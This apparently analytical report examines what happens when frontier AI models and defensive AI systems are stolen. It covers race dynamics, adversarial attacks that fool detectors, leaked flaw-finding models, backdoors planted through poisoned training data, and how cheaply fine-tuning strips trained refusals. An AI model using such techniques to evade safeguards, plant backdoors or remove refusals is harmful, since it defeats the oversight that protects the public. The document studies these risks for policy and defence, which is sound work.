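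If every team knows every capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. It chooses

s = Δ / e

again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With two teams and the same numbers as before, the average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67% instead of 50%. More information about rivals thus makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns its lead is very small cuts safety almost to nothing, because any more would let the other team overtake it.

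In this version, a known theft that halves the leader's lead also halves its safety. A theft that nobody notices leaves the leader's behaviour unchanged, although the leader may lose the race. Frequent reports of espionage could therefore reduce caution as much as the thefts themselves.

The model's assumptions make a dangerous result more likely. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, every gain in safety reduces speed, and teams choose only once. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually and several developers can share them, a team loses much less by finishing second.

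Real people do not always behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them choose the unsafe option more often, and being ahead made them choose it less often. Theft might therefore make the thief more careful and the leader less careful, so its overall effect is uncertain. The result comes from exploratory analysis of a game, so it is only weak evidence of how laboratories or governments would behave.

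### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which theft leads to this kind of race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The security forecast uses RAND's levels and puts OpenBrain at SL2 in early 2026, working towards SL3 but far from able to stop a state from stealing its models. Chinese intelligence has to decide whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk facing stronger security.

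In the scenario "AI 2027", China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, in February 2027. The American government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, which do little damage. A spy continues to pass algorithmic secrets to Beijing. By the autumn DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. When researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model has aims of its own, opponents of a slowdown argue that the company's lead is too small to allow one.

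The scenario is an informed story and gives no evidence of how likely such a theft is. Its assumption about the speed-up matters most for the balance between the rivals. Under the lead-time formula, two thirds of the gain is permanent if the pace triples, but only one fifth if the pace rises by 25%. DeepCent also has fewer chips than OpenBrain, so it might not get the full benefit from the same model.

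### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different response to a narrow lead. They expect that no major power would allow a rival to gain overwhelming superiority through AI, and that each could prevent it by damaging the rival's projects. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state could start with espionage and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends making these steps clear in advance, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of each other's work.

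Pruet and colleagues set out when sabotage would be tempting. They imagine two countries, one of which leads in AI while the other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's programme or wait. If AI improves gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, an attack becomes more attractive. As a simple rule, the weaker country attacks if

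p × D > C

where p is its estimate of the chance that the leader will soon get such an advantage, D is the harm it would then suffer and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If D is five times C, it attacks when it thinks p is above 20%.

Critics doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, object that MAIM relies on preventive attack, while nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states cannot reliably tell how close a rival is to a breakthrough. They could miss one, or bomb a data centre because of a false alarm. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay if the target has copies of its weights elsewhere.

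Theft is an alternative to sabotage, because a country that can copy the leader's model has less to fear from the leader's advantage and less reason to attack. Security strong enough to stop all theft would remove that option. It would also keep out the spies and saboteurs on whom MAIM depends, so a leader with perfect security might face a frightened rival that could not see how far the leader had got.

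### When espionage reassures a rival

Pruet and colleagues observe that a country is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond, and that poor knowledge of a rival can create fears that invite an attack. Spying sometimes reduced such fears during the Cold War. In the late 1950s many American officials thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs helped end that belief, and by September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 later barred the two countries from interfering with the satellites they used to check on each other.

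A human source can have the same effect. In 1983 some Soviet officials feared that the NATO exercise Able Archer might conceal a real attack. Rainer Rupp, who spied for the Stasi at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was coming. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, so it is hard to know how much his reports mattered.

Espionage can reassure a rival or alarm it, depending on what the spy finds. In the example above, a spy who lowers the estimate of p from 30% to 5% prevents an attack, while one who raises it from 10% to 60% causes one. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that better knowledge can also encourage aggression by revealing weaknesses. They add that AI may make important discoveries inside a single data centre, with almost nothing for outsiders to see. Satellites that could count missile launchers can't show how capable a model is.

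A spy can reassure a rival by reporting a programme's test results, schedules and budgets, without copying any model weights. This is the best argument for tolerating some espionage, but it doesn't extend to the theft of models. In practice, the victim may be unable to tell whether a spy has taken only information or the model too, because an intruder who reads test results may also have access to the weights.

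*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how AI is making Chinese espionage against Taiwan harder to trace. The Israeli security firm Dream reported that in July attackers used up to eight AI agents over four days to map 21 Taiwanese government systems and take more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not determine which model they had used. Another firm, TeamT5, reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. Lee notes that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products. An attacker running a stolen American model would also be invisible to its developer, and would have a more capable tool. Such anonymous intrusions are likely to cause suspicion.

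Some people defend theft because they think a balance is safer than a monopoly. On this view, a narrow gap removes both the leader's temptation to dominate and the follower's reason to attack. Theodore Hall, a physicist who passed American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, said decades later that he had feared an American monopoly. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI, asking how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, makes rivals more likely to race too.

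The argument that a balance helps to prevent war is strongest when each side can survive an attack and knows that the other can too. Nuclear deterrence took years to reach that condition, and two countries with equally capable AI models may not be in it, especially if whoever attacks first gains most. In the racing model, however, an equal race is the most dangerous kind. A balance may help to prevent war, but it gives each side less time to prevent an accident with a rushed AI model, so its overall effect depends on which of these is the main danger.

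### Stolen defences and missile defence

Stolen defensive technology can be as dangerous in a rival's hands as a stolen weapon, as missile defence shows. Suppose that country A has 60 interceptors, each able to stop at most one warhead, and country B has 400 warheads. If B attacks first with all of them, at least 340 get through. If A attacks first and destroys 90% of B's warheads, only 40 remain, and A's shield might stop them all. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack but could make a first strike look survivable. If B stole the design and built its own shield, each country would have reason to fear a first strike by the other. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited missile defences because of this kind of danger.

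The theft of missile-warning research could instead make both rivals safer, because a country that can trust its own warnings has less reason to launch missiles in a hurry. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for a launch of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. Better detection software, even stolen from the United States, would have made both countries safer that night. A modern rival would still need suitable sensors to benefit, and it could also study the stolen work for ways to evade the owner's system.

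A flaw-finding model is harder to classify, because a thief can use it to repair its own software or to attack someone else's. Repairs take months and depend on many software owners, while an attack may need only one unfixed flaw. A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would therefore probably help the thief attack others before it helped the thief protect itself. Of these kinds of defensive work, missile-warning software is the least likely to destabilise a rivalry if stolen, and a flaw-finding model is among the most likely.

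## How exposure weakens the defence itself

Theft can weaken the victim's defence even if the thief never builds anything with what it took. A rival can study a stolen detector to learn what it misses. The rival can also use a stolen flaw-finding model, or just the model's findings, to attack. An intruder may also alter the system while copying it. Nearly all the public evidence on these harms comes from commercial security products and academic tests.

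### Small changes that fool a detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually look for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here x is the original input, such as an image, f is the model, y is the correct answer and δ is the change to the input. ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, measured for example by the number of altered pixels or by the largest change to any single pixel.

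Knowing the weights makes the search easier because the attacker can calculate which way to change the input. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel (∂L/∂x). An attacker who can only query the model has to estimate this gradient. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers, so testing them one at a time would take more than a million queries for a single step.

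A simplified example shows how much knowing a detector's weights helps an attacker. Suppose the detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in random directions typically moves the total by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can make all the changes push the total the same way, which moves it by 2, a hundred times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but changes too small for a person to notice can add up in them too.

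### Attacks with and without the weights

An attacker without the weights usually needs more time and more queries, but can often still succeed. In 2018 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used only queries to try to make an image classifier give wrong answers they had chosen. When the classifier returned its probabilities, they succeeded 99% of the time, with a median of about 11,500 queries per image. When it returned only a label, they succeeded 90% of the time but needed about 2.7 million queries. An attacker with the weights typically needs tens or hundreds of steps, and can run them all on their own computer, where the model's owner cannot see them.

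Newer methods have narrowed the gap. *ColorFD* (2026) tested ways of hiding jet aircraft from three detectors that search overhead images. The best versions of its own method, which does not use the weights, succeeded in 78%, 80% and 99% of cases. The best existing method in the comparison achieved 80%, 79% and 99%, and the paper describes its results as comparable to those of white-box attacks. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) used even less information, only the position and label of each object the detector reported. Combining its tool with an existing black-box attack reduced the average extent of the alteration from 0.987 to 0.072, with a similar success rate.

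Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection to a detector that anyone can query. It protects a missile-warning model much better, because an outsider would have to launch a missile for each query and would still not see the model's answer. With a stolen copy, a rival could test thousands of simulated launches in private and see the model's answers, although it would need good data on how its missiles appear to the victim's sensors.

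Published work on military targets generally uses public images and civilian detectors, as *ColorFD* does. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute that works for the defence ministry, reported in 2020 that patterned patches could hide aircraft from a detector in aerial photographs. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme on such attacks in 2019, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which developed defences and open-source tools for testing them. A later programme, SABER, aims to build a team that attacks the military's own battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. The public results cover research models, so they don't show how often such attacks would work against a system in service.

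They also favour the attacker in that a researcher can alter an image directly, whereas an enemy has to alter the object and hope the change works in all weather and from every angle. An air force can paint a parked aircraft but has far less control over the heat from a missile's exhaust.

### Cylance and Proofpoint

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public database of attacks on AI systems, many of them exercises by researchers. Two of its commercial cases, both from 2019, show how much outsiders can achieve without stealing any weights.

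Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to separate harmful programs from harmless ones. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber read Cylance's patents and public talks, then turned on detailed logging in the product, which exposed how it scored files. They found a second model that could overrule the neural network and learned to disguise malware so that the second model would clear it.

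According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the disguise worked on about 85% of the malicious files that the researchers tested. In Cylance's own tests, it worked on 50%. The company learned of the problem on 18 July and had distributed a fix by 21 July. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with software flaws, expected the fix to stop that disguise, but judged that what remained of the model would almost certainly still allow attackers to find others.

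Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter left numerical scores in the headers of the messages it processed. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and used them to train their own copy of the model. By studying the copy, they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint argued that the danger was small. The copied score was an intermediate result in a spam engine, and the product did not use it directly to block messages. Most customers also had a newer engine, which adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient and so could not be copied in the same way. Proofpoint has an interest in playing down the problem, but these details suggest that a copy of one component is much less useful than a copy of the whole defence.

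The closest case to real theft is an exercise that Microsoft's own testers ran in 2020. They entered the company's network through a valid account and copied a model and its training data. They then prepared misleading inputs offline and used them to defeat the live service. MITRE's account gives no success rate, so the exercise shows only that the sequence works. In a 2021 exercise, researchers at the security firm Kaspersky built their own copy of one of the company's malware detectors and used it to get most of their altered files past the original. A thief with the weights does not need to build a copy, and knows that whatever fools the stolen model will fool the original until its owner changes it.

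### The defenders' head start

The same model can find flaws for repair or for attack, so Project Glasswing depends on defenders going first. They close a flaw in time if

time to find + time to check + time to repair + time to install < head start

where the head start is the time until attackers have a similar model. Mythos Preview has greatly reduced the first of these times, but people still do most of the checking, repairing and installing. AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month gap implies that an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between August and November 2026.

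Repairs to open-source software are far behind that schedule. Openwall (2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 97 repairs among 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May. By 2 November it showed 629 among 5,087, an increase of about 3.2 repairs a day. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The pace hasn't increased. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a dashboard figure of 421 repairs after the August update, which works out at about 3.4 a day before that update and 3.1 a day since.

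This calculation probably overstates the delay. Some reported findings are false and need no repair, and Anthropic can miss repairs that maintainers make without an announcement. The flaws are also less serious on average than Claude's ratings imply. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

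Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic service for businesses, customers used a less capable model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but that average can include only repaired flaws. When Anthropic gave the figure, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported.

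### When the model or its findings leak

If someone stole a copy of the model, the thief's targets would lose their head start. The thief would still have to search for flaws, turn them into working attacks and find computers with the affected software. But the thief could keep doing this as developers released new software, so repairing today's flaws would not make the copy useless.

A stolen list of findings takes less work to exploit, because it includes the steps to reproduce each flaw. For example, Mythos Preview found that an attacker could forge security certificates accepted by wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and so run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Maintainers have since fixed the flaw, but a thief who had the record before then could have used it against any of those devices.

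The list loses value as users install repairs. Anthropic knows exactly what is on it, so after a leak it could tell maintainers which flaws to fix first. If a model were stolen, Anthropic could at best run its own copy on important software and hope to find the same flaws as the thief. There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws, as Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Such overlap also means that attackers may already know some of the flaws on the list.

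Giving more defenders access to a model lets them repair more software but also increases the risk of a leak. If each of about 200 member organisations had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be 87%. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier, without needing a copy of the model.

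Some security specialists doubt that Mythos gives defenders much of a head start. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, attackers can already do much of this work with other models, and stealing Mythos would add little. AISI's tests suggest otherwise, at least for complete attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. But this lead was months at most, and Anthropic expected other companies to reach the same level soon.

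### Mythos and classified American systems

On 11 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had taken only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

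An unnamed American official later gave a more limited account, reported in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together under Project Glasswing, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, though this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The official's account is more specific than Warner's second-hand summary and closer to the test. Neither account gives the number of systems, the seriousness of the flaws or the access that the testers gave the model. If the model started inside the network, for instance, an outsider with a stolen copy would first have to get in.

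Even the limited version matters for the theft of defensive research, because the test must have produced a record of weaknesses in classified systems. That record would be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than most of what those systems contain. The test also suggests that a thief with a copy of the model might find the same weaknesses without the record. The agencies presumably began repairs straight away, but have published nothing about their progress. The NSA then lost access to Mythos during a dispute between the government and Anthropic, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters, but a thief could have kept using a stolen copy.

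During that dispute, more than 100 security experts and company leaders wrote to the government to get restrictions on the Mythos models lifted. The Associated Press quotes them as saying the models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If they are right, secret networks are at risk from other models too, whether or not anyone steals Mythos.

### The Shadow Brokers and FireEye

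Two earlier thefts of hacking tools that did not use AI show how much the damage depends on what the victim does next. In August 2016 an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools it had obtained from the NSA. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA.

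The repair did not prevent the damage, because many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May, 59 days after Microsoft issued the repair, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. The English health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya followed on 27 June and caused losses that the White House put at $10 billion. It also used stolen passwords to spread, so it would have done some of this damage without the NSA's tools. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

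Some of the tools had spread before they were published. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of them since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The group may have reconstructed them from an attack it had observed.

FireEye, an American security company, announced on 8 December 2020 that attackers had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. It published more than 300 rules and other measures to help anyone detect the tools, and listed the software flaws that organisations should fix first. No major attack with the stolen tools has become public.

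Prompt disclosure probably helped, but FireEye also had two advantages over the NSA. Its tools contained no zero-days, so patches already existed for the flaws they exploited. The thief, whom the United States later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, wanted to spy quietly and did not publish the tools for criminals to use.

A leak of Anthropic's findings would resemble the NSA's loss more than FireEye's, because most of the flaws on the list have no patch. Anthropic could not publish the details without helping every other attacker, but it could warn maintainers privately and tell users which products to disconnect or watch closely. Anthropic follows the usual convention of waiting 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available. WannaCry struck two weeks after that 45-day period would have ended, and still infected hundreds of thousands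 of unpatched computers.

### A model that its owner can no longer trust

An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to alter it. MITRE reports that researchers at Trend Micro, a security firm, found more than 8,000 badly configured stores of software packages on the internet. These held more than 1,000 AI models, and about 70% of the stores let outsiders change their contents. A well-run defence programme would separate permission to read from permission to write, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account may get both.

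*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is relatively easy to notice because the model's test scores fall. Subversion can involve a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A military system with a backdoor might pass every test and then ignore any target with a certain marking. Nobody has publicly shown this in a deployed weapon.

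Planting a backdoor may not take much access. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so a subtler backdoor could be harder to plant. They also describe a researcher who, without breaking into DeepSeek, put text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data for its R1 model and let users bypass the model's safeguards.

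After a break-in, the owner can check whether anyone has altered the weights by comparing their hash with one recorded earlier and stored elsewhere. The comparison is useless if the intruder poisoned the data before training, since the recorded hash then belongs to a model that already has the backdoor. The owner has to test the model's behaviour instead, and a good result removes only part of the doubt. If p is the initial chance of a backdoor and d is the chance that the tests would find it, the chance that a model has a backdoor after passing is

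p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 10% and d at 50%, a model that passes still has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor. That may be acceptable in a mail filter, but an air force would hesitate to rely on such a model to detect an attack. Retraining on data from before the intrusion would give more assurance, if the owner knows when the intruder first got in. Google took up to 19 months to find Ding's uploads, so an owner may need data that is more than a year old. Even an intruder who altered nothing can leave the owner doubting the model and having to retrain it, because the owner cannot be sure that nothing was altered.

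### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. The users can then change the key and keep using the system. By this standard, a defence that fails when its weights leak was never sound, and its owner should spend less on secrecy and more on robustness.

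This is good advice for designers, who should test a detector against attackers who have its weights. But nobody yet knows how to build a detector that fully withstands such attackers. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues described a record-setting classifier that kept only 74% accuracy under white-box attack, even on a standard test with tiny images and very small changes. Ciphers with published designs do far better because their security rests on the key, and a neural network has no equivalent. Retraining a detector changes its weights, but the new version often makes the same mistakes as the old one, especially if it learns from the same data. The Kaspersky researchers relied on this when they used one model to fool another.

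The damage from a leak therefore depends on how quickly the owner can replace the exposed part. The times below are rough estimates unless a company is named.

| Exposed part | Replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and encryption keys | New ones | Minutes to days |
| Filtering rules | New rules | Five minutes between updates at Proofpoint |
| A small detector | A modified or retrained model | Three days at Cylance, for a partial fix |
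| Unfixed software flaws | Repairs that users install | Weeks to years |
| A frontier model | A better model, while the stolen copy keeps working | Months |
| Recordings of missile launches | Recordings of new launches | Years |
| Warning satellites | New satellites | Years to decades |
| Algorithmic insights | None, because a rival cannot unlearn them | Never |

Temporary secrecy is useful if the defender replaces its detectors quickly. If a rival needs 20 days to find a way past a stolen detector and the owner replaces it every 30 days, the rival has at most 10 days to use what it found. If the owner replaced it every 15 days, the rival would have no time to use it, as long as the new version did not share the weakness. Commercial filters can change this quickly because their makers can update them remotely. A military system may need weeks of testing before each change, and an update that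 makes it miss real missiles could be worse than the leak.

Using several different detectors also helps. MITRE describes how the makers of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, altered logos enough to fool one part of a commercial detection system. Other parts still caught the sites. American missile warning similarly combines infrared satellites with ground radars, so radar could still detect a missile that the satellites' software missed. But it would do so later in the missile's flight, leaving defenders less time to respond.

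Weaknesses in the sensors are the hardest to remove. The Space Force could retrain FORGE's software if a rival stole it, but the new version would receive the same kind of infrared data from the same satellites. A rival that had learned what those satellites cannot detect could exploit that knowledge until the United States replaced the satellites.

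## Whether safeguards survive the theft of a model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the refusals trained into it (model-level safeguards) but not the system-level safeguards that surround the running model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, uses this distinction in the tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

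The distinction matters mostly for general models such as Mythos Preview, so nearly all the evidence is civilian. A missile-warning detector has no refusals for a thief to remove. It analyses a recording and either issues a warning or doesn't, and its safeguards are the crews and procedures that decide what happens next. A country that stole the detector would use its own crews and procedures instead.

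### Filters, account checks and human approval

A request to a commercial model passes through several other programs. Filters, often smaller models called classifiers, look for dangerous requests and answers and block them. The company checks who its customers are, monitors what they do and can close their accounts. The company or the customer also requires a person to approve some actions.

A thief who runs the weights on other machines leaves behind any safeguards outside them, without having to find or defeat those safeguards. The owner also can't correct mistakes in the stolen copy. If it discovers that certain wording gets round the model's refusals, it can retrain only its own copy.

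A simple calculation shows what the filters add. If they miss a share f of harmful requests, the model fails to refuse a share r, and the two kinds of failure are independent, then the share of harmful requests that succeed is

f × r

If 5% of harmful requests get past the filters and 10% get past the model's own safeguards, and the two fail independently, only 0.5% succeed. A stolen copy has no filters, so 10% succeed, twenty times as many, even though the thief has not altered the model. In practice, the same unusual requests tend to get past both safeguards, so the filters probably reduce successful requests by less than this factor.

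CAISI's tests suggest that refusals do little on their own. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that had no system-level safeguards but kept their trained refusals. One test, ExploitBench, used the same 41 browser flaws as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 and measured how far each model got towards taking control of the program. Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible milestones, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38%. Their refusals therefore did not prevent them from writing exploits when the request had no openly malicious purpose. A thief with the weights of Mythos Preview could probably have done the same on the first day. The published scores don't show how often the models refused during the test, so their full abilities may be greater.

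Refusals are a poor safeguard for flaw-finding work because a defender checking whether a flaw is serious may ask for the same exploit as an attacker. The company can tell them apart by checking who is asking, but the model has only the text of the request. A flaw-finding programme therefore depends heavily on the company's checks, which no longer apply once the model is stolen.

### Why trained refusals are easy to remove

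Refusals usually come from fine-tuning, which changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned earlier stored in its weights. Further fine-tuning can therefore change the responses again. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals in 13 open-weight models depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity, which helps explain why removing refusals does little damage to a model's other abilities.

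In early work from 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's paid service, for less than $0.20. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from about 2% to nearly 90%. With a hundred harmful examples, the share for the smallest Llama 2 chat model rose from under 1% to 80%. After fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions instead, the same Llama model answered about 16% of the harmful requests, so someone can weaken refusals without meaning to.

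Later that year Simon Lermen, Pranav Gade and colleagues published two papers on larger Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion weights. They removed the refusals from each for under $200 and reported that the models kept their general abilities. By July 2024 Dmitrii Volkov could remove the refusals from a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights in one minute, and from one with 70 billion in half an hour, using a single accelerator. Renting an accelerator costs a few dollars an hour, so the cost for either model had fallen to a few dollars at most.

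Removal is cheap because it needs so little data compared with the original training. A model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token in both, so

cost of removal ÷ cost of training ≈ tokens for removal ÷ tokens for training

Fine-tuning Kimi K2 on a hypothetical set of ten million tokens would take less than a millionth of the computing that Moonshot used to train it on 15.5 trillion. Fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model, so a thief with only enough accelerators to run a very large model might have to rent or buy more.

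Some thieves would not have to remove any safeguards. Developers normally keep the version of a model from before its safety training, and some also keep versions for their own tests that refuse very little. An intruder who can reach the weights of the released model may be able to reach these too.

### Attempts to make removal hard

Since 2024, researchers have tried to build refusals that withstand fine-tuning. The best-known method is TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards), which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published in August 2024. TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until the attacks stop working. In the original tests, its safeguards held for thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a single update of the weights. That December, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat it.

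Other defences have also proved weaker than their developers claimed. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that compared such claims with independent tests. Papers proposing a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but in independent tests the best defences held for only several hundred.

*TamperBench* is the broadest independent test so far. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, with 40 trials to find the best settings for each kind. The models had up to eight billion weights and included five hardened versions of a Llama 3 model, one of them hardened with TAR. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The study counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10%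 of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, to exclude models that tampering had ruined.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one kind of tampering. The limit on how much ability a model could lose matters because, without it, some models looked more harmful while becoming much less capable. A convincing answer may also be wrong, so the score does not measure practical danger directly. Still, a thief needs only one method that works and can keep trying indefinitely on a private copy. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) concludes that simple attacks can work against defences meant to resist fine-tuning.

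Current defences probably delay a competent thief by hours or days. That delay could matter against an amateur with a tiny budget, but it would make little difference to a state that had spent months stealing the model.

### Abilities that were never in the weights

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability out of the model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and did not noticeably reduce unrelated abilities. The models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed. According to the paper, they were more than ten times as resistant to such fine-tuning as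 models protected by existing defences that developers apply after training.

The protection was limited, because the models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. A thief might therefore only need to connect the model to a good library. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training. A state with its own specialists could supply far more than 300 million tokens.

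In August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become without its safeguards. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The refusals disappeared, but the altered model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. In biology it did slightly better than other open-weight models of the time. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to release the model.

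These tests suggest that removing a refusal is much easier than adding an ability. Mythos Preview can already write exploits, so a thief would only need to remove its refusals. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked because few users need to know how to make a biological weapon, so the developer could remove the subject. A model that finds software flaws needs to understand in detail how software fails, and filtering out that knowledge would leave it of little use to defenders.

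### The refusals of distilled models

A distilled copy contains none of the original model's weights, so it inherits refusals only if the distiller's training data include them. A distiller who asks the original for help with coding and mathematics will see few refusals and can delete them. The copy's refusals then come mainly from the model it was built on and from its own developer's safety training.

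A developer that trains a model on another model's replies could also copy its safeguards by accident. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred examples of safe replies to a fine-tuning set made Llama models considerably safer. If 0.1% of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax were refusals, MiniMax would have collected 13,000 examples.

The White House memo of April 2026 that accused China of distillation also said that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This wording fits stolen weights better than distillation, because a distiller does not receive the American company's safeguards and so cannot strip them. It is more useful to ask whether distilled models have adequate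 safeguards of their own.

Several small experiments suggest that distillation weakens refusals. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a Llama 3 model on the answers of Meditron, a medical model. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to the distilled model, Meditron and the original Llama model. Another model judged 43 of the distilled model's replies unsafe, compared with 33 of Meditron's and 23 of the original Llama model's. Meditron was a poor example to learn from, though, since it failed on two thirds of the requests itself.

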